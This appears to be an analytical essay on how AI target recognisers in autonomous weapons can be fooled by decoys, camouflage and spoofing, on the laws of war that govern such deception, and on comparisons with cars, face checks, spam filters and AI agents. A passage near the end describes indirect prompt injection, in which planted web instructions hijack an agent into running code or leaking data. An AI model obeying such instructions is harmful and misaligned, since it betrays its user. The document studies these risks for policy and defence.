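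Training on a wide variety of patterns could make a recogniser last longer. Humphreys thought developers would need thousands of pictures of trucks in the new paint, but ARMOR used 780 labelled pictures, none of which showed the patch later used against it. Zheng and colleagues retrained three of the patch-finding defences on a large mixture of patches and tested them on two types it left out. Against one of these, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71 per cent, while Adyolo's rose only from 18 to 22. Variety helps, but not reliably, and these tests used patches on people rather than paint on trucks.

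Retraining the software to reject inflatable tanks narrows what it counts as a tank. The more realistic the inflatables, the more real tanks it is likely to reject as well. Retraining it to recognise trucks painted with stripes doesn't carry this risk, because that widens what it counts as a truck.

The essay in War on the Rocks calls the period before the other side retrains its software a "window of first exposure", which it describes as probably short but of unknown length. Even a short window could be enough if an army hid its best pattern or decoy until the day of an attack, so that the enemy's software had no earlier exposure to it.

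### The video that doesn't come back

Retraining depends on learning of the weapon's mistakes, and a weapon without a link sends back no video of them. On this argument, losing the link removes both the human check on each strike and the army's means of improving the next drone.

How much this slows an army down depends on what else it can see. Suppose four strikes in five normally hit real targets, and a new decoy lowers this to three in five. If the army sees the results of 50 strikes, it will count about 30 hits on real targets where it expected 40. Bad luck alone would produce a result that poor about once in a thousand times, so the army should notice. If reconnaissance drones film only one strike in five, the army will have ten results and count about six hits where it expected eight, which bad luck would produce about one time in eight. It would need several times as many strikes before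 it could be confident that anything had changed.

Missed targets are harder to notice than false strikes. Another drone may find a wrecked dummy, but there is no wreck to find when a pattern hides a truck from the weapon.

The argument has limits. Pictures of the striped trucks spread on social media, so Ukrainian developers could have started retraining without any drone video. A weapon that locks onto a target chosen by an operator also sends pictures until the connection fails, often including the moment when its software first labels the target. Developers also need labels for the video. Wang and colleagues point out that aerial footage is abundant but labelled pictures are scarce, because a person has to mark each object by hand. To label decoys, that person also has to know which tanks were real, and a drone's last frames may not show it.

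The loss of video matters most for weapons that select their own targets deep behind the front, where few other drones are watching and no operator saw the target first.

Armies could make up for part of the loss by testing their recognisers against their own dummies and patterns before launch. Defence organisations pay for some of the research. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research supported Bagley and colleagues, and Singapore's DSO National Laboratories helped to fund Wu and colleagues. No army appears to have published the results of testing a weapon's recogniser against deception, and a list of failures would be useful to its enemies. The trials that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in September could have included an inflatable decoy near the route at little cost.

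## Who is harmed when a deception works, and what the law asks

A deception that gets past a weapon's defences can let a real target escape, waste the weapon on a decoy, or lead it to hit something civilian. One strike can do all three. For example, if a drone hits an inflatable tank beside a farmhouse, the drone is wasted, the real tank escapes, and the blast may kill the family in the house.

The harm to the family is the most serious because the deaths cannot be undone, whereas an army can launch another drone and look for the tank again, and both armies expect losses of this kind. This ranking is less clear over a whole war than for a single strike, since a missile launcher that escapes may go on to kill more civilians than the stray drone did.

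### How the harm reaches civilians

The most ordinary way for a deception to harm people is through a decoy near homes. The weapon works as its makers intended, except that it mistakes a dummy for a real target, and the blast reaches people nearby. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 weapons strike decoys. If the decoys stand on random sites, and one site in 20 has people within reach of the blast, one or two of the 30 strikes will endanger somebody. Software that halved the number of decoys struck would halve that figure too. But if the enemy puts every decoy beside a house, all 30 strikes will endanger somebody, and the better software will still leave 15. The people who choose the sites can therefore affect the harm more than the people who write the software.

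After a countermeasure leads a weapon away from its target, the weapon still has its warhead, and its software may start searching again. It can then turn to something that has nothing to do with the deception.

Someone could also redirect a weapon at civilians on purpose. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, gives a hypothetical example in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024). In an occupied town, a vendor hands out turtle figurines with a pattern on their shells that makes the occupier's automatic sentry guns classify them as rifles. The guns shoot dozens of people walking home, and the uproar leads the occupier to withdraw them, as its enemy intended. Kwik took the turtle from a laboratory experiment, and there is no public report of anyone doing this in a war.

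Indifference is probably a more common motive than malice. An army may want the enemy to waste its shots and not care where they land. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) gives an example from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy English homes.

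### The Atlantic Conveyor

The best-known case of a misled weapon turning towards another object is from the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982 Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. An Exocet flies towards its target's expected position and then searches with its own radar, so nobody could correct the missiles after launch. The ships fired chaff, clouds of reflective material that create false radar targets. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant container ship, and twelve men died.

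Hansard (1983) records that a rear admiral had told journalists that missiles aimed at the aircraft carrier Hermes were deflected and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship. The MP Tam Dalyell asked the defence secretary whether he had authorised the statement. The minister, Peter Blaker, replied that the missiles had been fired at the whole group, had failed to acquire a warship, and had then locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, "which was at the edge of their search area". He mentioned the chaff but did not say that it had deflected the missiles from a warship onto the merchant ship, which is how people often tell the story.

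Other accounts give the chaff a larger part. Britain's Ministry of Defence judged at the time that the frigate Ambuscade had used chaff to lure the missiles away from herself, according to its letter to the prime minister's office, *Exocet Attack, 25th May*, which the government declassified in 2012. A caption on a website about the frigate, on the page *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, states only that the chaff "may have diverted the missile".

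A self-published reconstruction, *Atlantic Conveyor*, gives a sequence of events that fits most of this. The missiles passed behind Ambuscade, apparently dropped the false target and searched again. Ahead of them, Hermes was coming out of her own chaff bow first. The Atlantic Conveyor was turning and lay almost side-on, so she would have returned the larger echo. This is an inference from the ships' positions, because nobody has a record of what the missiles' radars detected.

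It seems safe to conclude that the missiles homed in on the ship without human direction after failing to lock on to a warship, and that nobody meant to send them there. Chaff probably contributed. It is less certain that they had been heading for Hermes in particular.

The Atlantic Conveyor was a lawful target because her cargo, according to the official dispatch in The Gazette, included helicopters and stores for a forward airstrip. But the missiles had no information about her cargo, and would presumably have responded in much the same way to a passenger ferry of the same size lying at the same angle.

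The case also shows a risk of onboard defences against deception, because a weapon that correctly rejects a decoy and resumes searching may hit a bystander instead. Its designers can avoid this by having it destroy itself or dive into empty ground once it has lost its first target, though it would then miss some real targets.

### Ruses, perfidy and doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States is not. Article 37 permits ruses, meaning tricks that mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule, and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. Dummy tanks, striped trucks and false radio signals are therefore lawful in principle.

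The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to be civilians in order to open fire at close range. Perfidy is fairly easy to identify when a person is deceived, but Kwik asks what happens when only software is deceived. For example, a pattern on soldiers' uniforms might make a weapon label them "civilian" and spare them, and they might then attack it.

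Kwik prefers to read the rule against perfidy as covering only the deception of people, arguing that a machine simply executes its programming. On that reading, soldiers who use a pattern that makes a weapon label them as civilians have deceived a person if an operator sees the label and cancels the strike, but the same pattern may be a lawful ruse if the weapon is unsupervised. The alternative reading, which he also considers reasonable, treats the software as an extension of its user's will. That reading seems better for civilians, because an army that loses soldiers to false "civilian" labels has a reason to remove the label from its weapons, which would put real civilians at greater risk. Under either reading, a separate rule prohibits misuse of the red cross emblem, so painting one on an ammunition truck is unlawful even if only a classifier sees it.

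An attacking army has stricter duties. It must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. It must also refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Without a human link, nobody can call off the strike after launch, so whoever launches a weapon that searches for its own target has to do most of the verification in advance, for a whole area.

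Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and an attacker who is unsure whether a house or school is being used for military purposes must presume that it is not. A classifier's score cannot settle whether there is doubt, because a deceptive pattern can raise the score. Requiring a score of 0.9 before an attack would not have protected the people with the turtles. The commander has to judge whether there is doubt, and may have information the software lacks, for instance that the enemy has scattered dummies among farm vehicles.

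Under the same treaty, deceivers too must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations and, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas. An inflatable tank may not be a military objective in the ordinary sense, but putting one in a village square to draw fire is hard to reconcile with the duty of constant care. Kwik accordingly argues that a deceiver may not go ahead when it is "blatantly obvious" that the weapon will go out of control in a crowded street.

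Neither side can use the other's violation to excuse its own. If an army hides its decoys among houses, the enemy still has to weigh the lives of the people in those houses before attacking.

### When the deceiver becomes the attacker

The army that launches a weapon must weigh civilian harm against military gain. The deceiver must do so too if the deception is itself an attack, rather than only a defence against one. Lawyers disagree about when a deception counts as an attack.

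Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Placing a sticker to fool a weapon isn't violent in itself, but Kwik notes that lawyers working on cyber operations have come to look at an act's effects. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, applies a similar idea to someone who interferes with a weapon without taking it over completely. The interferer is responsible if they choose the targets or intend the weapon to hit civilians. If they only foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the army that launched it apparently keeps the attacker's duties.

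Kwik wants to go further and give the deceiver those duties whenever the harm is foreseeable. He argues that a careful army may be unable to notice a pattern designed to be invisible to people, so if the deceiver has no duty to take precautions, nobody protects the civilians.

Whether a deception counts as an attack depends on the method. Kwik thinks that handing out the turtles would plainly be an attack, because the deceiver wants the guns to shoot civilians. Hiding one's own soldiers from a weapon is much less likely to be one, since it makes the weapon less violent. Someone who tampers with a weapon's training pictures months before its use usually can't foresee where it will go wrong, so this would often fall short of an attack too. Planting a secret trigger, known as a backdoor, is different because the deceiver then decides when and how the weapon fails.

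William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, welcomed Kwik's new research project on the subject and offered preliminary thoughts in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He sees a strong argument that someone who takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause death or damage has become the attacker. He finds it difficult to call it an attack when someone only deflects the missile, without directing it at another target. The violence would still be that of the state that fired. He expects many cases in between to be hard to settle.

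The difference matters for spoofing. Suppose an army sends false satellite signals that push incoming drones away from its airfield, and the only place they can come down is a town. On Kwik's test the army is probably attacking, since it can foresee the result, and it would have to weigh the lives in the town against the value of the airfield. On Boothby's view it is probably defending itself and has only the general duty of care. Boothby also raises, but leaves open, the question of a missile that a defender deflects into a neighbouring country, as Russia is accused of doing with Ukrainian drones in the Baltic.

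Kwik's test may reach too far. A dummy tank is meant to make the enemy waste shots, so damage somewhere is foreseeable, yet few lawyers would call putting one in an empty field an attack. He confines his argument to countermeasures aimed at AI, because the army launching the weapon may be unable to notice them, but that justification weakens as a trick becomes familiar. Boothby's position covers too little, because a deceiver who knows that a drone will come down in a town, but hasn't picked the town as a target, escapes the stricter duties. For methods that send a live weapon somewhere else, Kwik's approach seems better, because the deceiver is often the only person who can know what is there.

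Either test requires evidence of what the deceiver knew or wanted. Kwik suggests inferring this from the method, since a backdoor triggered on command is unlikely to be an accident. He also wants armies to keep records and investigate failures, because the weapon's owner is likely to be the only party able to work out what went wrong. Investigation is difficult when a drone sends no video and then explodes.

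### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy on autonomous weapons, which binds only the US military, is unusually explicit about enemy countermeasures. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. It also requires weapons that use AI to be resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". The wording has changed since the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

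| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy in tests | "Adaptive adversaries" | "Adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| What testing should achieve | Ensure that the weapon works as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other constraints |
| Unmanned weapon meant to attack only targets that a person has selected | Must not select new ones if communications fail | No separate rule on lost communications |

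The 2023 version is stronger on countermeasures and area but weaker on the lost link. A drone that switches to choosing its own targets when jamming starts would now count as an autonomous weapon, which usually needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon can therefore permit what the 2012 rule told designers to prevent. (The earlier directive also allowed senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, so the change may be smaller in practice than on paper.)

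Under the glossary, a weapon that attacks an individual target or a particular group chosen by an operator is "semi-autonomous", which exempts it from the senior review. A category such as a model of tank doesn't count as a particular group, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

The value of a test depends on which countermeasures the testers consider realistic. A test against last year's inflatable decoys would satisfy the directive's wording if nobody had thought of this year's. The directive partly addresses this by requiring monitoring after a weapon enters service and tests to confirm that its software can be reprogrammed quickly. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its software or the expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This is a sensible safeguard, but it could slow the retraining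 the weapon needs to resist new decoys. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

The directive's text may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. The purpose, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

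The Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating its autonomous weapons policy passed on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December, though it may have revised the policy privately. Congress may write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive already uses that phrase, which doesn't mention countermeasures.

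Weapons programmes may not follow such policies. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on four said that their requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without such monitoring, an army is unlikely to notice that a new decoy has defeated a recogniser. Ten projects is a small sample, and the guidelines are in a memo, not the directive.

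### Two more years in Geneva

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have produced less detail. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called on the conference to adopt a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty based on those elements.

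The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal form open. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, but the convention works by consensus, so any one state has considerable power to prevent it.

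Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee, Anews reported.

The Red Cross still wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but deception makes "unpredictable" hard to define. If negotiators count a failure against a new decoy as unpredictability, the ban could cover nearly every weapon that selects targets with today's software. A weapon that is easy to fool could escape the ban if they consider only how it behaves when nobody is trying to deceive it. A requirement to test against realistic countermeasures, like the American one, would be a middle option that the experts could adopt without settling the larger argument. Restrictions on autonomous weapons apply to the people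 who use them, so the deceiver's duties would need a separate rule.

### Do limits on area, time and targets protect anyone?

The Red Cross and the American directive both rely partly on limits set before launch. How well those limits work depends on how the deception would harm civilians.

| Limit | Decoy beside homes | Weapon turns to another object | Enemy redirects the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
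| Area | Works if nobody lives there | Works if the weapon stops searching at the boundary | Fails if spoofing moves the boundary |
| Time | Little help | Limits how far the weapon can stray | Limits how far an enemy can lead it |
| Target type | No help against a good decoy | Works if few civilian objects resemble the category | Fails if a pattern changes the label |

Limiting the search area is the most useful restriction, provided the commander checks who lives there. In the earlier example, moving the search to a place where only one site in 200 has people nearby would cut dangerous strikes from one or two per attack to about one in every seven attacks, a much larger reduction than halving the software's mistakes would bring. The missiles that hit the Atlantic Conveyor found her at the edge of their search area, so a narrower search might have spared her, though it would also have made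 them less likely to find a warship.

A small search area is easy to set for a bridge or a parked aircraft but difficult for anything that moves. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 2 kilometres away after two minutes, so the weapon would have to search about 13 square kilometres to be sure of including it. After ten minutes the lorry can be 10 kilometres away, and the area grows to about 314 square kilometres. Launching from close by, or passing on a fresh position from a reconnaissance drone, therefore protects people in the area as much as a limit on its size does. Even a small area may be full of people, as it was in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was apparently looking for one kind of object around one petrol station.

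A limit on search time still works when an enemy sends false positions, but only if the weapon measures the time with its own clock, because a spoofer can also falsify the time carried by satellite signals. A drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour and stops searching after two minutes can stray at most 6 kilometres during the search.

Limits on target type work best when few civilian objects resemble the target, as with tanks but not military lorries. The sensor matters as much as the list of permitted targets, since a missile that can distinguish only large echoes from small ones can't be restricted to warships. A rule against targeting people would also have kept the sentry guns in Kwik's story from firing at anyone, whatever the turtles looked like, but it wouldn't protect someone standing beside a targeted truck.

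Spoofing is so common in the war in Ukraine that a commander should expect it. Kwik argues that the launching army must account for an enemy's foreseeable countermeasures. If so, a search area whose boundary depends on satellite positions alone looks like a poor precaution. A commander could check the boundary against camera matches and inertial sensors, keep the search short, and leave empty ground around the area at least as wide as the likely error. On a crowded front there may be no room for this margin, and the commander would then have to use a weapon with a working link or not attack.

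## What this shows about machine perception facing hostile inputs

When a weapon selects its own target after losing its link, an opponent chooses much of what its sensors record, nobody confirms the match before it attacks, and nobody can undo the strike. Other machines usually avoid at least one of these problems. A factory robot may crush a good part with nobody watching, but nobody has arranged the parts to fool it. Smugglers try to fool software that scans luggage, but a guard can open the bag. Spammers try to fool email filters, but the user can recover a wrongly blocked message from the junk folder.

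David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in IEEE Spectrum why hostile inputs matter more in war. Fooling a classifier takes careful work, so in everyday life a designer might hope that nobody will bother, but an enemy army has the time and the motive. Armies also prefer to send machines to the places most dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has most control over the surroundings.

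### Why a test score says little about an opponent

Suppose the makers of a recogniser test it on 1,000 harmless objects, and it wrongly labels ten of them "tank". Eight of the ten errors come from one kind of object, water tanks on trailers, of which the test included only ten examples. The other 990 objects produce two errors. The overall error rate is an average, weighted by how common each kind of object is:

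$$\text{error}=\sum_k q_k e_k = 0.99\times 0.002+0.01\times 0.8\approx 0.01$$

Here q is the share of objects that belong to kind k, and e is how often the software misidentifies that kind. The testers took the shares from ordinary roads. An enemy who parks 100 water trailers beside a road changes the shares, and the software identifies 80 of the trailers as tanks.

Better training may not help. If the makers halved the errors on everything except trailers, the test score would rise from 99 to 99.1 per cent and the enemy would still get 80 false matches. If the test had contained no trailers at all, the score would have been 99.8 per cent, but the weapon would have had the same weakness.

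An enemy still has to find an input that fools the weapon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), says that recent methods can fool a classifier without prior knowledge of it, typically by submitting fewer than 1,000 inputs and reading the answers. An enemy can't test inputs this way on a weapon in flight, so without a captured copy it has to learn from the few strikes it can observe. In this respect a weapon is better protected than most civilian systems, since anyone can buy the car or run the software and practise on it.

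### Cars that read road signs

Researchers have repeatedly fooled road-sign software in experiments, but complete cars have been harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop software from detecting a sign. They tuned the stickers on two public detectors and tried them on four recent car models, three times for each combination of attack, detector, car and type of sign. The attacks failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent against detectors that were not used for tuning.

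The other two combinations succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate of 6.67 per cent therefore understates the risk to that car's owners, because an attacker who knows the model can choose a sticker that works.

The failures happened partly because the software in three of the four cars kept each detected sign in memory until the car had passed the sign's position, even if the researchers had removed the sign a minute earlier. As with patterns on trucks, hiding a sign is therefore harder than faking one, because a sticker has to prevent detection every time the software checks, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

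The difference can be large. Suppose a car gets ten independent looks at a sign. A sticker that hides the sign on 90 per cent of looks hides it on all ten only 35 per cent of the time. A fake sign that fools the software on just 10 per cent of looks succeeds at least once 65 per cent of the time. A weapon that attacks after a single match has the same problem with a poor dummy. Its designers could require a match on at least five looks out of ten, which would nearly eliminate these false strikes, but a pattern that hid a real tank on 90 per cent of looks would then almost always succeed. (Successive video frames are not really independent, and a good dummy may fool the software on every look.)

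The tests took place on sunny afternoons at 5 miles an hour. The slow approach probably gave the cars more chances to detect each sign, so the stickers might work better at normal speeds.

Newer attacks use light that people can't see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto signs with equipment costing less than $50. Success rates reached 100 per cent in some physical tests, including some from a moving vehicle. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reported high success rates for an infrared display against 12 recognition models. These results mostly concern recognition software, and a car that remembers signs or checks a map might behave differently.

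In both cases a driver looking through the windscreen would see an ordinary sign. An operator watching a drone's video doesn't have a separate sensor like the driver's eyes.

Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, simulated road markings that look like a car from one position. At 30 to 40 miles an hour, the illusion began to work about 8 metres away. That left 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, less than the 1.5 seconds they give as the minimum for a safe manoeuvre. In another simulation, *Beyond Crash* (2026), a hostile car drove ahead of an automated one and displayed changing patterns. On 34 of 39 routes, it led the automated car to a destination the attacker chose.

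Drones that follow people are closer to weapons than cars are, because tracking software steers them. Xie and colleagues tested a patterned umbrella on three commercial drones, flying each one ten times, and it fooled each drone on most flights. It drew the DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, on six flights, although that drone never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed on six flights and the HoverAir on eight. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, so here too the result depended on finding the right pattern.

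Like the weapon, an automated car can make irreversible errors, such as causing a fatal crash. It also faces hostile inputs, but only occasionally, because most people who put things beside roads don't want cars to crash. An attentive driver can also overrule the software, so a driverless taxi is closer to the weapon.

### Faces at an unattended gate

At an unattended gate, software compares a face with a stored picture and opens a door if they match. Someone who wants to get through can control part of the input. In an early experiment that NIST cites, researchers printed spectacle frames that caused face recognition software to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

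The real-world cases that NIST cites come from online identity checks and are older than the car tests. ID.me, a company that several US state agencies used to verify benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures of others or used deepfakes. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had got fake driving licences past the same service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The company could count only the attempts it noticed, so the 80,000 figure doesn't show how often the deception worked, and neither case involved a physical gate.

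A gate avoids two of the weapon's difficulties. Its owner chooses the lighting, distance and camera, and can hide other sensors nearby, whereas a weapon has to work in surroundings the enemy may have prepared. When a match is doubtful, the gate can stay shut and send the person to a staffed desk, with only a short delay. Whether a mistake can be undone depends on what the check protects. A benefits agency may recover some of the money it paid to an impostor, but nobody can reverse what an intruder does inside a building.

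### Agents that act on other people's pages

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. If it opens a page where a stranger has written instructions for it, it may follow them instead of its user's. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and warns that attackers could hijack agents to run code of their choosing or leak private data. It says security research on agents is at an early stage. It lists a benchmark, AgentDojo, that measures how often such hijacking works, but gives no rates.

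A hijacked AI agent can do anything its tools allow, while a fooled classifier can only return a wrong category from its list. The possible harm from an agent therefore depends mainly on what its user has permitted it to do. Like an autonomous weapon, an agent faces hostile inputs, and it often acts without human confirmation because people use agents to avoid approving every step. Unlike a drone in a dive, which has only seconds to act, an agent booking a hotel can stop and wait for its user's answer.

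Some of an agent's actions are easy to reverse, such as editing a file that has a backup, but sending a confidential document to a stranger isn't.

| System | Who can choose its inputs | Who can stop a wrong action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects its own target | The enemy, over ground it controls | Nobody | No |
| Car that reads signs | Anyone who can reach the roadside | An attentive driver, if there is one | Not after a crash |
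| Unattended face check | The person in front of the camera | Usually nobody at the time | Partly |
| AI agent on the web | Anyone whose page it opens | The user, if the agent asks first | Depends on the action |
| Spam filter | Every sender | The user, afterwards | Usually |

### What NIST expects of defences

NIST's 2025 taxonomy says that fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions, and calls the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Earlier research supports this. Researchers bypassed ten published methods for detecting deceptive inputs in one study, and defeated 13 defences in another by designing an attack for each.

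NIST cites a proof that detecting an attack is as hard as resisting it. In Xie and colleagues' tests on recorded video, one existing check raised an alarm for 61 per cent of attacks with the original umbrella patterns, but only 3 per cent after the researchers redesigned the patterns to get past it. A second check raised an alarm more often for a plain umbrella (66 per cent of the time) than for the redesigned patterns (52 per cent).

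According to NIST, three kinds of defence have proved resilient: training on deceptive examples, classifying many copies of an input with random noise added, and formally verifying a model's behaviour. They reduce accuracy, need more computing power, or both. NIST also warns that compressing a model to run on a small device, such as a small drone's limited computer, preserves its weaknesses and adds new ones. Adding a second type of input, such as thermal imaging, doesn't automatically help, because a heated replica can deceive that too.

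In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are constraints meant to stop an AI system from producing prohibited output. Vassilev adapted the reasoning of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of axioms can't settle every question in mathematics. Developers can add a rule for each prompt that gets through, but there will always be another that does. A year earlier, Vassilev had spoken of theoretical limits on existing defences, according to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025).

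The proof is about systems that people instruct in ordinary language, so it applies directly to agents but only by analogy to a weapon's classifier. It also doesn't show how hard the next successful prompt will be to find, which is what matters in practice. Vassilev aims to make finding one take more resources than attackers have. He recommends having the system's own testers search constantly for new attacks, updating the system continually, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly.

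That strategy suits a company whose attackers are mostly criminals. It suits an army less well, because the opponent is often a state, with the resources of a state, and a strike on the wrong building cannot be undone.

### When a machine may act without confirmation

NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves aside how organisations should decide whether to use a system that attackers may be able to fool. The cases above suggest that acting without confirmation is defensible when most of these conditions hold:

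1. People who know the system's defences have tried to fool the complete system, and its owner knows their best result as well as the average.
2. Something that an attacker can't change limits the harm from one wrong action, and the number of wrong actions before somebody intervenes.
3. The owner learns of wrong actions soon, and keeps the evidence needed to find out why they happened.
4. Somebody can reverse the action or make good the loss.
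5. The system can decline to act without giving the attacker what they wanted.

The conditions can partly make up for one another. The owner needs less testing when mistakes are easy to reverse, but much better testing and limits when nobody can reverse them. A second check that doesn't share the software's weaknesses also becomes more valuable when mistakes are irreversible. It also matters who is harmed, because people living near a decoy haven't agreed to the risk, whereas someone who turns on a spam filter accepts the occasional lost message.

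The limit on the number of wrong actions is easy to overlook, but thousands of cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. Danks gives the example of financial markets, which adopted rules to contain sudden crashes after automated trading systems had set some off. He also explains that the third condition can fail because a system that processes data on the sensor itself may discard the original image, which a person would need to recognise the attack.

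A car that reads speed limit signs and changes its speed without asking the driver meets the conditions for some actions but not for others. Suppose it reads a limit of 20 kilometres an hour where its map gives 80. If the car always obeys the lower number and slows gently to avoid a collision from behind, an attacker can usually do no worse than delay it. The driver would notice the slow speed and could override it, and the car could save the image for the manufacturer. This design seems defensible even though researchers can fool the software.

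Speeding up because of a sign is different, because if an attacker makes a 20 sign read as 80, the car may kill a pedestrian, and accelerating gently only delays that harm. The car could refuse to exceed the limit on its map, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones. Driving through a junction because the software has found no stop sign is also unsafe, since Wang and colleagues found that a sticker could hide the sign from one car every time. The recognition software could be identical in all three cases, so whether the car should act alone depends on what it does with the software's output.

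### Why spam filters cope

Attackers have been fooling spam filters for more than twenty years, and people still use the filters. NIST traces the research to 2004, when two teams showed how to get spam past the simple classifiers of the time. Researchers have since evaded commercial products too, including a malware detector from Cylance and an email protection system from Proofpoint.

These filters are still useful because most of their errors do little harm, are easy to see and can be corrected quickly. Suppose 1,000 spam messages arrive and a new trick gets 50 of them past the filter. Users delete them and mark them as spam, so the company has 50 labelled examples by the evening, and the trick may no longer work by morning. An army whose weapons struck 50 dummies would have wasted 50 weapons and might have no labelled pictures to learn from.

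Filters can also pass doubtful cases to people. A commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, sent the ones it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the software. They had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimised patterns that most academic papers study. These attackers only need a trick that works, however crude, and the same is probably true of a soldier painting stripes on a truck.

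Correcting a recogniser quickly has a weakness, because an enemy can also manipulate the data used to correct it. In 2008 researchers showed that spammers could make a filter reject legitimate mail by filling their messages with words from such mail and letting the filter learn from them. An army that retrained its recogniser on pictures of dummies could face a similar problem if the enemy had designed the dummies to mislead the software during retraining.

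Mistakes by malware filters are harder to tolerate than mistakes by spam filters, since one missed program can do damage that takes months to repair. They are tolerable partly because an organisation can keep backups and disconnect an infected computer. Even a spam filter would be much less acceptable if it immediately deleted every suspect message and kept no copy. It would be just as accurate, but a user who never received a job offer would have no way of knowing that the filter had made a mistake.
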